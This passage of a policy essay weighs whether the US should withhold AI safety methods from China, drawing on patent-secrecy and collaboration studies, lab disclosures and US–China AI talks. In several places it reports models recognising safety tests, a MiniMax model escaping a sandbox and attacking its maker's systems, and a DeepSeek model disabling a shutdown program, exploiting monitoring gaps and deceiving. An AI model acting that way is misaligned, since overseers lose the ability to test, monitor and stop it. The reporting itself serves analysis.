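Flerov's inference could work for AI too. If American laboratories that had published regularly on detecting deception all stopped in the same few months, researchers in Beijing would notice. They would have less reason than Flerov to be sure of the cause, since companies also stop publishing to protect their profits.

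## What secrecy orders and severed collaborations cost research

The graphite episode suggests that secrecy can mislead a country's own allies, but we can't tell from one episode how much secrecy usually harms research. Economists have tried to measure the harm by studying policies that affected thousands of researchers at once. In the 1940s and again from the 1950s on, the American government ordered inventors to keep their work secret. After 2018 it made working with Chinese scientists risky. Neither policy was about AI safety methods, so the economists' estimates are only a rough guide to how much secrecy would harm AI safety research.

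### Eleven thousand sealed patent applications

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to seal any patent application whose disclosure might harm public safety or defense. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who received an order could not get a patent until it was lifted and had no right of appeal. Telling anyone about the invention without permission could mean two years in prison.

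Any one of four reviewing agencies could have an application sealed, but all four had to agree before the office would unseal it. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the secrecy order in force. Then, on 30 November 1945, the office lifted almost all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to estimate how much the secrecy had hindered innovation. His main measure is how often later patents cite an earlier one, which shows roughly how much closely related invention followed it. He couldn't simply compare sealed patents with unsealed ones, because officials had picked out the important inventions to seal. Sealed patents were eventually cited more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same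 field and year.

Gross used filing dates to test whether secrecy did harm. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 stayed secret for a few months. For each year, he measured the gap between sealed and unsealed patents in the same technical class. If secrecy did no harm, the gap should have stayed about the same as the period of secrecy got shorter. The method depends on officials having applied the same standard throughout the war, and Gross found little sign that they changed it. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

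Across all patents, he found no clear effect. But among inventors outside the government's wartime research program, sealed patents from 1940 were about 13 percentage points less likely to receive at least one citation than those from 1945, relative to unsealed patents of the same year. Contractors in the program showed no such loss, perhaps because they could get permission to share a secret invention with other people who needed it, especially military suppliers.

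Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions made three or four years later, which Gross calls a missing generation of follow-on invention. After that the difference faded, so the ideas don't seem to have been lost for good. The Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947, so his data lack earlier ones. As a check, he traced new technical words from patent titles through later patents, including those from before 1947, and found a similar pattern.

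### What the firms did next

Secrecy orders also seem to have changed what firms worked on. Gross compared firms that had received at least one order in a field by the share of their wartime applications that were sealed. His estimate implies that a firm with all its applications sealed was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with almost none sealed, after allowing for their prewar records. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. For firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the late-1940s difference was 67 points, while large firms showed no clear change.

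Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks the small firms really did less research, because large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. That is a reasonable guess, but patent records can't show whether it is right.

Product catalogs from the chemical company Du Pont offer some evidence that secrecy delayed the commercial use of inventions. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary wartime patents appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from sealed patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

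The policy kept the inventions out of print. New words from the titles of sealed patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. Gross didn't test whether Germany or Japan would have used the inventions or obtained them another way. He also couldn't tell whether American invention as a whole suffered, because the most heavily sealed fields were growing fast both before and after the war.

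### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Congress made the system permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Orders now last a year, and the government can renew them. The Federation of American Scientists lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) measures the effect of secrecy orders. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so the study counts citations to the earlier patents that secret ones build on. Suppose an inventor applies for a radar patent in 1985 that builds on an antenna patent from 1978, and the government seals the radar patent. Other inventors can't learn from the radar, so they may also do less with the antenna. The economists counted how many new patents cited the antenna patent while the radar patent was secret. They compared this with the count for another 1978 antenna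 patent that had the same number of citations by 1985, but whose follow-up the government had not sealed.

The comparison covered 505 older patents and 1,244 matched ones, and used only secrecy orders that had lasted more than three years. While the orders were in force, the 505 older patents each received about 1.4 fewer citations, against an average of 3.3. That is a drop of about 40%, or 29% in a statistical model better suited to small counts. The gap had not closed five years after the secret patents were published.

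Patents at that time usually took about two years to appear anyway, so an order lasting less than a year shouldn't have made any difference. The economists found no clear effect for such orders, which supports the study's design.

Most of the loss was among inventors more than 1,000 kilometers from the older patent's owner. Inventors within 500 kilometers showed no clear loss, perhaps because they could pick up ideas by talking to people. By the study's averages, defense contractors cited the older patents about a quarter less and other firms about 70% less, which fits Gross's finding that secrecy hurt outsiders most. The study left out foreign citations, so this was mostly a loss to American invention and not to America's rivals.

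The matching can balance only recorded characteristics, and the inventions under secrecy orders may have differed in other ways. The sample also includes only inventions that the government later released, so the harm to research from keeping the others secret could be larger or smaller.

### The crackdown on research ties with China

In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists, about 90% of them over links to China. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage that ran until early 2022. Few of its cases included espionage charges, and many were about researchers who had failed to report Chinese positions or income.

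Neither program made research secret. Scientists in both countries could still read each other's papers, so studies of this period measure the effects of lost contact between people.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) followed 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and compared them with 78,086 scientists who had worked with foreigners but not with anyone in China. The table gives the average number of citations to the papers a scientist published in one year.

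| Foreign co-authors | Papers from 2015–2018 | Papers from 2019–2021 | Later figure as share of earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China | 384 | 147 | 38% |
| Only in other countries | 114 | 48 | 42% |

Citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them. If the scientists with Chinese co-authors had followed the same trend as the other group, they would have had about 161 citations for the later papers. They had 147, which is 9% fewer by this method, called difference-in-differences. After adjusting for factors such as earlier output and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues put the loss at about 10%. The number of papers in biomedical journals fell by only about 2%.

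The estimate is only right if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the investigations. This is plausible, because they did so before 2019 and the gap opened a year before the pandemic. But the scientists with Chinese co-authors were much more highly cited to begin with, and China's pandemic restrictions may have added to the later losses. Other researchers may also have become reluctant to cite them, in which case their work may not have got worse. Since the NIH investigations and the China Initiative began within months of each other, the study can't really separate their effects.

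Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed their laboratory. Most of the others had not been under investigation, but several no longer started projects with Chinese colleagues or had changed their research topic.

### Money, careers and students

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is newer and covers science and engineering more widely. It matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second. Scientists who stopped publishing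 may have moved to companies, so the difference doesn't mean that 3% gave up research.

Many in the first group changed topics, and they lost less money than those who didn't. In politically sensitive fields, though, scientists who changed topics had even larger losses. Changing topics also didn't help scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. The study can't show how much of the loss came from the government rejecting applications and how much came from scientists choosing not to apply.

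Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024) that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programs, and that the output of ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States fell by 8–11%. The economists attribute this to a chilling effect from perceived hostility, because changes in formal policy can't explain all of it.

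*Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the idea that attitudes matter. American scientists and policymakers judged research proposals that were identical except for whether a key collaborator worked in China or Germany. Both groups were less willing to support the version with the collaborator in China, and more of them wanted conditions attached. The country must explain the difference, since nothing else varied. But participants may be stricter or more lenient with real proposals than they were in the experiment.

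### The effect on Chinese science

The evidence on the Chinese side is more divided. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had depended heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had depended on Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by about 6% relative to the second group's, and its number of papers in top journals fell by about 9%. Its total number of papers hardly changed. These researchers found new co-authors, but less prominent ones.

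The most-cited third of the researchers lost about 13% of their citations, and the middle third about 6%. Losses also tended to be larger in fields that Americans dominate, where an equally good replacement is harder to find.

Aghion and colleagues roughly calculate that without the crackdown, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. They call the national effect modest because China's output kept rising steeply, but a sixth of a country's papers in top journals seems a large loss. They also note that Li and Wang, using a similar design in 2024, found a considerably smaller effect on individual researchers.

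Flynn and colleagues found no such decline among researchers in China. They compared Chinese scientists who had cited American work with those who had cited British work, whereas Aghion and colleagues studied people who had worked with Americans. Both results could be right. A scientist who relied on American papers could keep reading them, but one who relied on an American colleague lost knowledge that wasn't in the papers. If so, cutting collaboration while still publishing would mostly deprive a rival of this tacit knowledge.

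### What this could mean for alignment research

Nobody has done a similar study of alignment research, so applying these results to it is inference. The most useful finding is probably that secrecy hurt outsiders much more than contractors. If the US government classified alignment methods and gave clearances to staff at a few large companies, those companies might lose little. University groups, small nonprofits and new firms would lose more, and many of the people who would otherwise test the companies' methods work at these organizations.

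When a small field loses researchers, fewer people are left to do their work. In the peacetime study, the older patents received an average of 2.3 citations while the follow-up was secret, compared with 3.7 in the matched group. If only three or four teams in the world would have followed up a new method of detecting deception, losing one or two of them could mean that nobody finds the method's main flaw, whereas in a large field someone else probably would.

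The harm also depends on how long the secrecy lasts. Holding back a paper for a month or two while the developer fixes a flaw probably does little harm. But AI researchers often post results within weeks, so they don't have the two-year wait that made short secrecy orders harmless for patents. A method kept secret for three years might apply only to models that nobody uses any more.

In the crackdown on ties with China, the NIH investigated a few hundred people, but the losses extended to tens of thousands. A rule against sharing certain alignment methods with China could likewise lead researchers to avoid Chinese colleagues altogether, or to avoid the subject. Researchers who leave alignment can easily find other work in AI, most of it capability research. But much alignment research takes place inside companies that don't depend on federal grants, so the funding losses may matter less there.

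None of these studies measures what the United States gained in security, and the gain could outweigh the harm to research. Suppose publishing a detector would lead to six improvements that both countries could use. If secrecy reduced this to four in the United States and one in China, the United States would be three improvements ahead, but both countries would have worse detectors than if the first one had been published. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the lead is worth, which patent and citation counts don't measure.

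## What AI companies publish and how far it travels

The patent and citation studies measured what happens when a government closes off research or contacts that used to be open. Much AI safety research is still open, so withholding it from China would mean no longer publishing it. How much difference that would make depends on what Chinese developers read, use and could work out for themselves.

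### What the American companies show and what they keep

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish research papers on safety. With their main models they also publish reports, usually called system cards or model cards, which describe how the company tested the model and what safeguards it added. A researcher in Beijing can read these on the day they come out.

The companies keep private the weights of their strongest models, the training data and most of the code. A system card might report that a new model cheats on fewer coding tasks than the last one but leave out the training examples that reduced the cheating. A competitor would learn that the problem can be reduced, and perhaps roughly how, but would have to rebuild the method and find out for itself what goes wrong.

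The published results are also hard to compare. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's latest AI Index, most frontier models (the most capable ones) lack standardized measures of safety, fairness or factuality. A reader can see that a company thinks its method worked, but often can't tell whether it worked better than a competitor's.

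Most of this secrecy looks commercial, because the companies hide their weights and training recipes from each other as well as from China, yet let China read their safety papers. Anthropic does want to keep advanced chips and copied models from China, but it doesn't ask for the same limits on safety knowledge in its policy paper.

Companies sometimes publish their failures too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and it brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR released a detailed report in late August. Developers anywhere, including in China, could learn from it what to look for in their own tests.

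### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR's investigation is also part of a dispute over how OpenAI treats safety information. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The three replied in an open letter on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

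OpenAI said an investigation found that three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared.

The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

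Both accounts could be partly true. An outside investigator needs internal material, and a company can reasonably have rules about who hands it over and in what form. Someone could break such a rule while doing what the job required. Outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the researchers sent.

The effect on the people who stayed may matter more. The letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that, "until last week, were an integral part of working at OpenAI". The three have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because after the NIH investigated a few hundred scientists, thousands of others with Chinese co-authors did less well. An OpenAI employee who isn't sure which details count as sensitive will probably tell an evaluator less.

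As far as public accounts show, none of this kept any information from China. The organization was apparently an American nonprofit that OpenAI had invited in. A company that treats contact with its own evaluator as a leak first loses outside criticism of its safety work, while its published papers remain as easy to read in China as before.

### How much safety research China produces

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, counts Chinese technical papers on the safety of frontier models. Its figures come from its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) and from the July 2026 edition, as summarized in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

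| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Not given |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

If Concordia AI counted the same way throughout, output almost quadrupled in two years. The first figure is a six-month average and the other two are single months, so the real trend could be somewhat flatter or steeper. The counts also don't measure the papers' quality.

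The subjects would be familiar to an American alignment researcher. The 2024 report already listed work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and on tests for whether a model seeks power. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes more recent papers that estimate the risk that AI agents will copy themselves. A later issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, covers a Chinese standards body's 90-page report on AI agent safety.

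China has the researchers to keep this growing. It has overtaken the United States in AI papers, citations and patent filings, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), although the United States still leads in frontier models and private investment. When one analyst ranked institutions at a large AI conference by the affiliation of each paper's first author, Tsinghua University came first with 174 papers and Zhejiang University came second.

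Money for independent work is much scarcer. Of the 28 key groups, 20 are at universities, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. EconoTimes cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who says that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Foreign nonprofits can't simply fill the gap, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and funds for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account.

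An American laboratory that published a deception detector would have plenty of academic readers in China, but fewer readers whose job is to attack other people's safety claims and who don't depend on a university, the state or a paying customer. This affects one of the arguments for sharing, that outsiders will find the flaws in a method.

### Would China find the methods unaided?

Chinese researchers already find many of the same problems as Western researchers. The newsletter Import AI describes a study in which Shanghai AI Lab assessed the safety of roughly 20 Chinese and Western models and got results similar to those of Western laboratories. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University more recently tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of loss of control were already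 present and measurable.

Some problems appear in Chinese models whether or not anyone in America publishes about them. One is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave well in the test and differently afterward. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found this ability in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) adds that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

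Suppose an American company had a secret way to write tests that models can't recognize. Chinese developers would have needed one within months of the Americans, and they would have seen what was wrong by reading their own models' written reasoning. They might still take a long time to find a solution, since they could know that a test had failed without knowing how to build a better one.

It is harder to show that China would have got this far alone, because researchers who read American papers every week can't tell us what they would have done without them. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the lab's published evaluations build on global best practices. Alibaba's Qwen team cited OpenAI's monitoring work when it built its own monitor.

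Chinese laboratories would probably rediscover most of the methods that companies now publish if they were kept secret, and within months rather than years. They have the people, they work on the same problems, and their models are only three to nine months behind. This guess is weakest for methods that depend on having seen a very strong model fail, because nobody can study such a failure without a model strong enough to produce it. With a gap this small, though, Chinese laboratories wouldn't have to wait long for one.

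### Papers, people and copied answers

Methods spread most easily through reading, but American and Chinese researchers also write safety papers together. Bucknall and colleagues show that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign source of co-authors for American safety researchers and kept that position through the end of the data. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the figures were incomplete, so their data don't cover the last few years.

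Those years may have been worse for contact between researchers. In 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology and several other Chinese scientific bodies boycotted NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in a dispute over which submissions it would accept, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. Anyone can still download the papers during a boycott, but it removes some of the conversations in which people learn what the authors tried first and why it failed.

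People carry that kind of knowledge from one employer to another. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese developer. Bucknall and colleagues say that American joint ventures in China significantly boosted the country's technology industry. But in 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory, led by Kaiming He, also introduced deep residual networks, a published design that made much deeper neural networks practical to train and greatly advanced the field everywhere. A ban on such contacts in 1998 would therefore have deprived American AI of some progress too.

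In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers without seeing the method used to make the original. If the original refuses to help with a bomb, the copy can learn to refuse too, unless the developer removes the refusals from the training data. The developer doesn't get the monitor used during the original's training or the tests used to catch it lying.

Someone who stole a model's weights would get more of a company's safety work than someone who only read its published research. The weights would retain the effects of safety training, at least until the thief trained them out. The thief would not get the monitors that run outside the model, or most of what the staff had learned about when not to trust it.

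Safety methods could therefore stay largely secret while capabilities leak. A rival that copies a strong model's abilities but has to invent its own safeguards is at greater risk of accidents than one that copied neither. A government that hides its safety research but can't stop the copying would add to that risk.

### Whether Chinese developers use what is already public

Until recently, most Chinese companies published little evidence that they tested their models for safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and nine had one by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure for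 813 of the models.

These figures measure disclosure and can't prove that companies neglected testing, since a company can test a model without reporting it. The count also starts in 2021 and gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. Even so, methods for testing models for harmful answers have been public for years, and British and American government testers use software that anyone can download.

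Other evidence suggests that uptake has been weak. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. A major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to another issue of AI Safety in China. The think tank also ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

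Chinese developers adopt safety methods that make their products better. Alibaba and Xiaomi both added defenses against reward hacking to their training, and in October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described how DeepSeek reduces the same problem in its agents. In May Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of frontier models, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Companies' customers and regulators notice misuse, but so far few of them would notice if a model became slightly easier to shut down.

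Methods meant only to prevent loss of control of AI seem to spread the least. If nobody uses the public version of such a method, keeping the next version secret protects little, and publishing it prevents few accidents.

Stagnation may also have another explanation. Nobody has a reliable way to keep a very capable model under control, so Chinese developers may have few useful safety methods to adopt. In that case, a real advance might spread much faster than the partial remedies have.

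### A change in the autumn of 2026

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist who covers Asian technology, argued on 1 December that Chinese companies were becoming more serious about safety. A week later, the state newspaper Global Times published *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), which adds the examples of MiniMax and a new policy at DeepSeek.

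| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese developer |
| DeepSeek | Commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
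| Z.ai | Carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages |
| Alibaba | Added new safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed |
| MiniMax | Restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model |

Most of these steps resemble things American companies had already done in public. A Chinese company could copy the format of a system card, an outside evaluation or a written risk policy from a website. Someone at Tencent has probably read OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, though the resemblance doesn't prove that Tencent learned from them.

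MiniMax's disclosure is the most surprising. The company said that during testing and training, M4 showed it could escape from a sandbox, an enclosed test environment, and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its defenses. It could easily have kept this to itself, but it also had something to gain from publishing, since being able to break into systems shows that a model is capable.

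It is too early to say how deep the change goes, because most of these steps are a few weeks old and the descriptions come from the companies themselves. The outside evidence is mixed. In October a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But the model could still turn off a program designed to stop it and exploit gaps in its monitoring, and it could follow instructions to deceive during long tasks.

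The timing of these measures matters more to the argument about sharing than any single measure does. If Chinese companies ignored public safety methods for five years and then began using them in one autumn, lack of access wasn't what had held them back. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, and notes that a party so concerned with control has little reason to tolerate machines that escape it. A developer that has only recently begun to take loss of control seriously will have more use for published methods than it had a year ago, so the case for sharing is probably getting stronger.

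### Chinese companies have secrets too

MiniMax will provide M4's restricted abilities separately, to a limited set of approved research institutions in China. Judged by who gets access, this is partly a restriction on foreigners. A company worried only about criminals could have vetted researchers in any country, although MiniMax may find Chinese institutions easier to check. Z.ai's staged release delayed everyone equally, which fits a concern about misuse. Alibaba may have kept its model closed as a precaution or for commercial reasons.

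In DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists after the World AI Conference of July 2026, one contributor noted reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open models. The contributor wrote that it was unclear whether the reason was concern about alignment or a growing worry about technology and know-how leaking out. By late October China had new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that it did not expect them to end the release of open weights.

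Some of the people who build these models dislike the trend. In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a widely read post arguing that the most advanced AI should be open, cheap and available to everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) quotes him as saying that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make that happen. He also wrote that he had to join the race because other companies would keep developing their models even if he slowed down. He is one engineer, and he was writing about access to AI in general, not safety research. But if the United States decided to stop publishing safety methods, the news would reach people who already suspect that American companies want to keep the best AI for themselves.

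If China responded to American secrecy with its own, the United States could lose access to Chinese models that its researchers use. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 as thoroughly as it did partly because anyone can download the model. American researchers who want to study the internals of a strong model without working for its maker often have to use a Chinese one. Chinese researchers have never had that kind of access to the best American models.

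## What the United States and China have agreed, restricted or proposed to share

Companies decide most of what Chinese developers can read about AI safety, but governments could overrule them. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had publicly agreed to give the other any method for making AI safer, and neither had forbidden its researchers to publish one.

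### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and no second round followed before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, neither country was planning to give up that control, so neither had to change much to keep the agreement.

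Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned follow-up talks as the first on AI under Trump. The talks took place in New York during the eighth round of trade negotiations, and CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry: China and the US Held Their First Dialogue on AI* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them. Finance and trade officials can set up a hotline, but they would need other participants to discuss how to detect deceptive behavior by a model during testing.

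Bessent said afterwards that he wanted the two sides to agree on what the main risks are. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bessent Says China and US Will Meet on AI Safety Again in Shenzhen* reports that he gave runaway AI agents and non-state actors as examples.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government published its own account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents, with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both accounts. The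 Chinese State Council's version is almost the same, but it calls the dialogue an "AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November".

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government still writes "AI". This disagreement hardly matters in itself, but the two governments will also have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, which is much harder to define.

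### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. Bessent had said on 10 November that this meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). But neither the official Chinese account, *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (Yang and Wang, 2026), nor Bessent's description of the trip in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) mentions a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in *What Should the US–China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (Caixin, 2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

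It is therefore unclear whether the exchange took place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough.

The accounts of Shenzhen also differ on what the leaders agreed. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Yang and Wang report only a general statement by Xi that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the promise would work. Bessent's version covers much more than the nuclear promise of 2024. It would also be very hard to check, because an inspector would need to know whether the officer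 who approved a strike had time to think about it or just accepted a machine's recommendation.

### Warnings, but no methods yet

Bessent came closest to promising a technical exchange in his speech of 10 November. He said the Americans expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said the two sides had already agreed on the incident channel.

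| What the two sides might exchange | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Views on risks and benefits | Both governments announced it |
| Warnings of serious incidents | Both governments announced it, but without a public procedure |
| Practices for testing models before release | The United States expects it, but it is not in either September text |
| Training methods, monitors or inspection tools | Neither government has announced anything |

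"Best practices" is a vague term that could cover both simple advice and working software. An American examiner might tell a Chinese colleague to run every test both with and without internet access, which reveals very little. The examiner might also hand over the software that runs the tests, which would save the colleague months of work.

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but nobody has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. If an American company's model escaped a test and got into a Chengdu hospital's computers, a useful warning would tell China which machines to disconnect and what traces to look for. It wouldn't need to include anything about how the company trains or monitors its models.

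Warning China about the incident would still reveal that the company has a model able to break into a hospital's computer systems. The US government might keep quiet for that reason, or because it didn't want to admit that an American system was out of control. It also can't pass on a warning until the company tells it what happened. The first real test of whether either government would warn the other will be an incident that only one side knows about.

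### What American export law leaves open

The main American rules on sending technology abroad are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. They cover know-how as well as goods, but they exclude published information, including journal papers, talks at open conferences and anything that people can freely read on a website. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, as long as the researchers intend to publish and haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. An American laboratory can therefore put a new deception detector online without a license, even if it knows that developers in Beijing will read about it.

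The rules are different for a method that the laboratory keeps private. Emailing it to a Chinese developer is an export, and so is explaining it in a California office to a Chinese engineer who isn't a permanent resident. Sharing most know-how of this kind still doesn't require a license, because the Commerce Department hasn't put it on its control list. But a license is required if the recipient is on the Entity List of foreign organizations that the department considers a security concern. The department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to that list in January 2025.

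Z.ai may read every safety paper that an American company publishes, but an engineer at that company would need a license to explain the unpublished details to Z.ai privately. American law therefore already restricts at least some Chinese companies' access to the tacit knowledge that Ding found so important for complicated nuclear locks.

The Commerce Department could restrict private alignment methods more widely by adding them to the control list, but it would first have to define them. Including RLHF would cover a technique that every chatbot developer uses, while excluding it would leave out the best-known alignment method that affects capability. In January 2025, the department issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, with an exemption for weights that developers had published. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule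 and not enforce it.

Restricting published methods would be much harder. Either the department or Congress would have to remove the exclusion for published information, and researchers would probably sue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A paper written in English would presumably have at least as much protection. Courts could still uphold a restriction, since they sometimes accept limits on speech for national security, but the government would have to explain why a particular safety paper was dangerous.

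The government has more control over research it funds. Under a directive President Reagan issued in 1985, the results of federally funded basic research stay open unless the government classifies them. An agency could fund a secret alignment program and classify it from the beginning. It couldn't impose secrecy on a method that a company had developed with its own money, except in special cases such as secrecy orders on patent applications.

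### Bills and rules on research with China

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban the import and export of AI technology between the two countries and bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese organizations, including universities. It defines AI broadly enough to cover alignment research, so an American professor who wrote a paper on deception with a colleague at Tsinghua could break the law if the bill passed.

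Hawley's bill went to a Senate committee and has not become law. It expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but Hawley could reintroduce it.

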